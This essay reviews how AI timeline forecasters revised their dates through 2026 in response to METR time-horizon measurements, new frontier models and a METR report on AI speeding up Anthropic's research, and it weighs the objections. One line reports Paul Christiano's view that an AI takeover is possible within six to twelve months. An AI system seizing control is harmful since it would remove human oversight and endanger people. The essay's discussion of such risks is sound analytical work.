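On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons. They had switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had also shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he required from three work years to one.

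A simple extrapolation can separate the new trend from the new requirement. *We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026), a critique of the update, puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 70 minutes. Starting from there in February 2026, with a constant doubling time, the dates are:

| Doubling time | Three work years required | One work year required |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | October 2031 | January 2031 |
| 4 months | March 2030 | September 2029 |

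These dates are later than Kokotajlo's because his model lets progress accelerate, but the proportions are still informative. Together, the two changes make the date 25 months earlier. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of those months, depending on which change comes first, and the faster trend accounts for the rest. In the same proportion, the lower requirement would account for five or six months of Kokotajlo's actual shift of about 18 months. The critique attributes about half of the shift to the requirement, but doesn't show how it got that figure. Lifland's revision also suggests a smaller share, since his date moved about as far as Kokotajlo's and the group does not say that he lowered his requirement.

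The larger part of Kokotajlo's revision therefore had decent evidence behind it, though not all of that evidence was new information about AI. The estimated doubling time fell partly because METR had changed its tasks and the group had reexamined old data.

The lower requirement is harder to defend because the only reason the group gave was "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". The critique objects that the group didn't specify what was impressive, and compares the explanation to a programmer's description of a code change as "fixed stuff because it now works". It proposes that every forecaster keep a public file with their distribution and record a reason for each change. Kokotajlo replied that his group could post small changes as they happen, although he was wary of the extra work. In the discussion of the April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted a reader's summary that their dates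 were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models seemed.

In January, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The model succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In March, Cotra raised her prediction to over 100 hours.

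Some increase was clearly right, because her old median allowed only one more doubling in ten months. But doubling every four months from 12 hours would give about 68 hours in that time, so reaching 100 would require even faster doubling. In November, METR used new tasks to estimate the best models at around 40 hours, or a working week. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that her January median was too low and that her March median may prove too high.

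Greenblatt reversed his revision of the previous August. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, but he considered this weak evidence because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. In his own experiments, AI had also completed months' worth of easily checked programming work. Redwood Research reports that his probability of automated AI research by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%. The higher figure is for a slightly easier milestone, and he gave perhaps 26% for full automation.

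Greenblatt's probability for the same event and date went from 25% to 15% and back up to 26% in about 15 months. Such reversals aren't necessarily a mistake. If a forecaster starts at probability p and follows Bayes' rule, the squares of all the changes until the question is settled should add up on average to p(1 − p), which is 0.19 for a starting probability of 25%. Greenblatt's two changes add up to 0.10² + 0.11², or 0.022. That is 12% of the expected total in almost a third of the time between his first forecast and the date, so by this measure he hadn't overreacted.

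FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the medians of 15 forecasters and groups, using roughly similar definitions. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all pushed their medians later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised moved to an earlier date. The post's author feels able to guess the direction of the next revision and sees that as a reason to revise now. The agreement among the forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them were watching the same METR graph and the same few models.

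### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview five days after the AI Futures Project's April update. Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. Doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes would have given about 1.7 hours, so Mythos Preview was between three and four months ahead of that trend.

Before METR had tested the model, *We need Git for AI Timelines* guessed a horizon of three to four hours and calculated that horizons were now doubling every 34 to 45 days. Drawing a line through only the last two scores produces estimates like this. At 45 days per doubling, the model's 50% horizon of about 16 hours would have grown to roughly 400 hours by November, ten times what METR reported.

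In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines "haven't changed much". Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved about seven months earlier, to November 2027, and Lifland's about five months earlier, to January 2030. These changes are modest given a surprising model and four months of other evidence. The group had already assumed in April that horizons were growing quickly, so only the part of Mythos Preview's score above that trend was new evidence.

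The group also treated that part mostly as a one-time jump. Lifland and colleagues took the growth in uplift that Anthropic's surveys showed over about seven months and spread it over more than twelve, to correct for Mythos Preview being above trend. This correction assumes the model arrived roughly five months early.

Good public evidence supported this interpretation. According to Wiblin, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in three months on Anthropic's internal capability index, but progress had returned to its old pace with the successor two months later, even though Anthropic's staff used Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin attributes the jump to Anthropic training a much larger model from scratch, rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as its predecessor. Companies will do this again every year or two, so forecasters should expect occasional jumps.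 Each would bring dates forward by a few months without making progress permanently faster.

Correcting the double counting in the old model pushed the August dates later. In early tests by P-Zero Research, however, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead took this as a reason to expect the Automated Coder sooner. These shifts partly cancelled out, so the overall change was small.

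The August revision was reasonable given the public evidence, but it now looks too small. METR later saw scores for unreleased models that ruled out a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Wiblin had warned in July that two data points two months apart couldn't settle the question.

Wiblin revised his forecast by more, moving it about a year earlier over the first half of 2026. His surprises included useful agents, revenue, Anthropic's reports of faster research and the jump with Mythos Preview. Horizons doubling every four months did not change his forecast, because he had expected that, and he counted AI's poor performance at running real businesses as evidence for later dates. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027. By July he could imagine it happening that year, and thought 2028 was plausible.

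Some people close to the companies went further, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, May 2026), he reluctantly concluded that AI research would be automated from end to end. His position gives him early information, but also a financial interest in people believing that conclusion.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. The trend is about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would take a little over four months. Fable 5.2's score was almost ten points above the trend projected from August's leading score of 161.

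In the previous section's example, a surprise of this size after three months would raise the chance of a much better method from 2% to more than 40%. Epoch AI sometimes recalculates old scores, so the August figure may not be strictly comparable. But GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 about a week later, and two companies are unlikely to both get such similar scores by luck.

Even so, the main revisions published that month did not cite either model as the decisive evidence. The AI Futures Project published new dates the day after Fable 5.2's release and named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single cause. The report had come out four days before the model, and anyone who accepted its finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled would already have expected high scores soon. At 28 points a year, a five-point gain takes about two months.

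Both models' work also fell below the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees, so forecasters had reason to move their dates less than they would have based on the scores alone.

### The revision that followed METR's report

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions since *AI 2027*:

| Published | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland | AGI or TED-AI, Kokotajlo |
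|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2028 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | end of 2030 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – |

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates largely because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research, the assumption that METR's report contradicted.

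On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the three, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. Even in his version of the model, the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's findings had less than a 4% chance of happening. The forecasters also put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

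A report could change forecasters' dates more than a record-breaking model could because it measured how much AI was speeding up research inside a leading company. Forecasters had mostly been guessing at this, with very little direct evidence. A new benchmark score changed their forecasts little because they already had many.

Whether the evidence was strong enough depends on the forecaster. Lifland's August distribution gave the Automated Coder roughly a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be able to automate coding, so his chance of one arriving by then could not have been higher. To go from 20% to more than 50%, he needed evidence at least four times as likely to appear if a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by then than if it would not. If he had started from 10%, he needed a factor of at least nine.

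METR's report alone might support a factor of four, but a factor of nine is hard to justify from an estimate that METR said could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The group also had evidence from extending two other trends. Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI could automate gave late 2027, and employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. Both rely on Anthropic's data, so they are less independent than they look. The group also said that it had published quickly and that its modelling might contain errors.

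Some of this evidence was available earlier. Cotra notes that in the week of METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to double the pace of progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people should have made many of the November revisions months earlier, and asks what they had expected METR to find.

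Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's interviews in 2025 had popularised the view that AI still needed major breakthroughs. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in March that timelines of one to four years fitted existing trends, but he now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months.

### Those who moved less

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His date differs only slightly from the AI Futures Project's. He objects more to people treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome and making plans that fail if it takes longer.

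Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disagrees more strongly, after first endorsing METR's findings. One objection is that Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without any extra help from AI.

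Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers anything like seven times as fast, a figure Tadepalli had used earlier to explain METR's result. If research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, working seven times as fast is worth having 49 times as many of them. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI, which seems absurd. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues. With the same formula, that implies a speed-up of only

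√(1 / 0.6) ≈ 1.3.

The figure of 1.3 is a useful check on employees' claims of a twelvefold speed-up, but it is probably too low. OpenAI asked people to compare its latest AI with GPT-5.2, which already helped them, whereas METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that ended before GPT-5.2 existed. The answers also describe OpenAI, not Anthropic.

Google's recovery is another reason to doubt that internal AI has greatly sped up research at the frontier. Its Gemini 4 models caught up on public benchmarks in the autumn, although Google had seemed to have weaker internal models than OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal AI gave a company a decisive advantage in research, Google should have fallen further behind. This evidence is only moderate, because a company can catch up by copying methods that others have already shown to work.

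Tadepalli calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". Expected evidence must balance, so someone who moved their date earlier because of Anthropic's results should move it at least slightly later because of OpenAI's survey and Google's recovery.

The most important objection for the later milestones is that METR's report covers AI that automates AI research, not how quickly such AI would learn to do everyone else's work. People with long timelines often expect that learning to be slow because it may require data from fields where results are hard to check. They could accept all of METR's findings and move their date for the Superhuman AI Researcher years earlier, while hardly changing their date for TED-AI.
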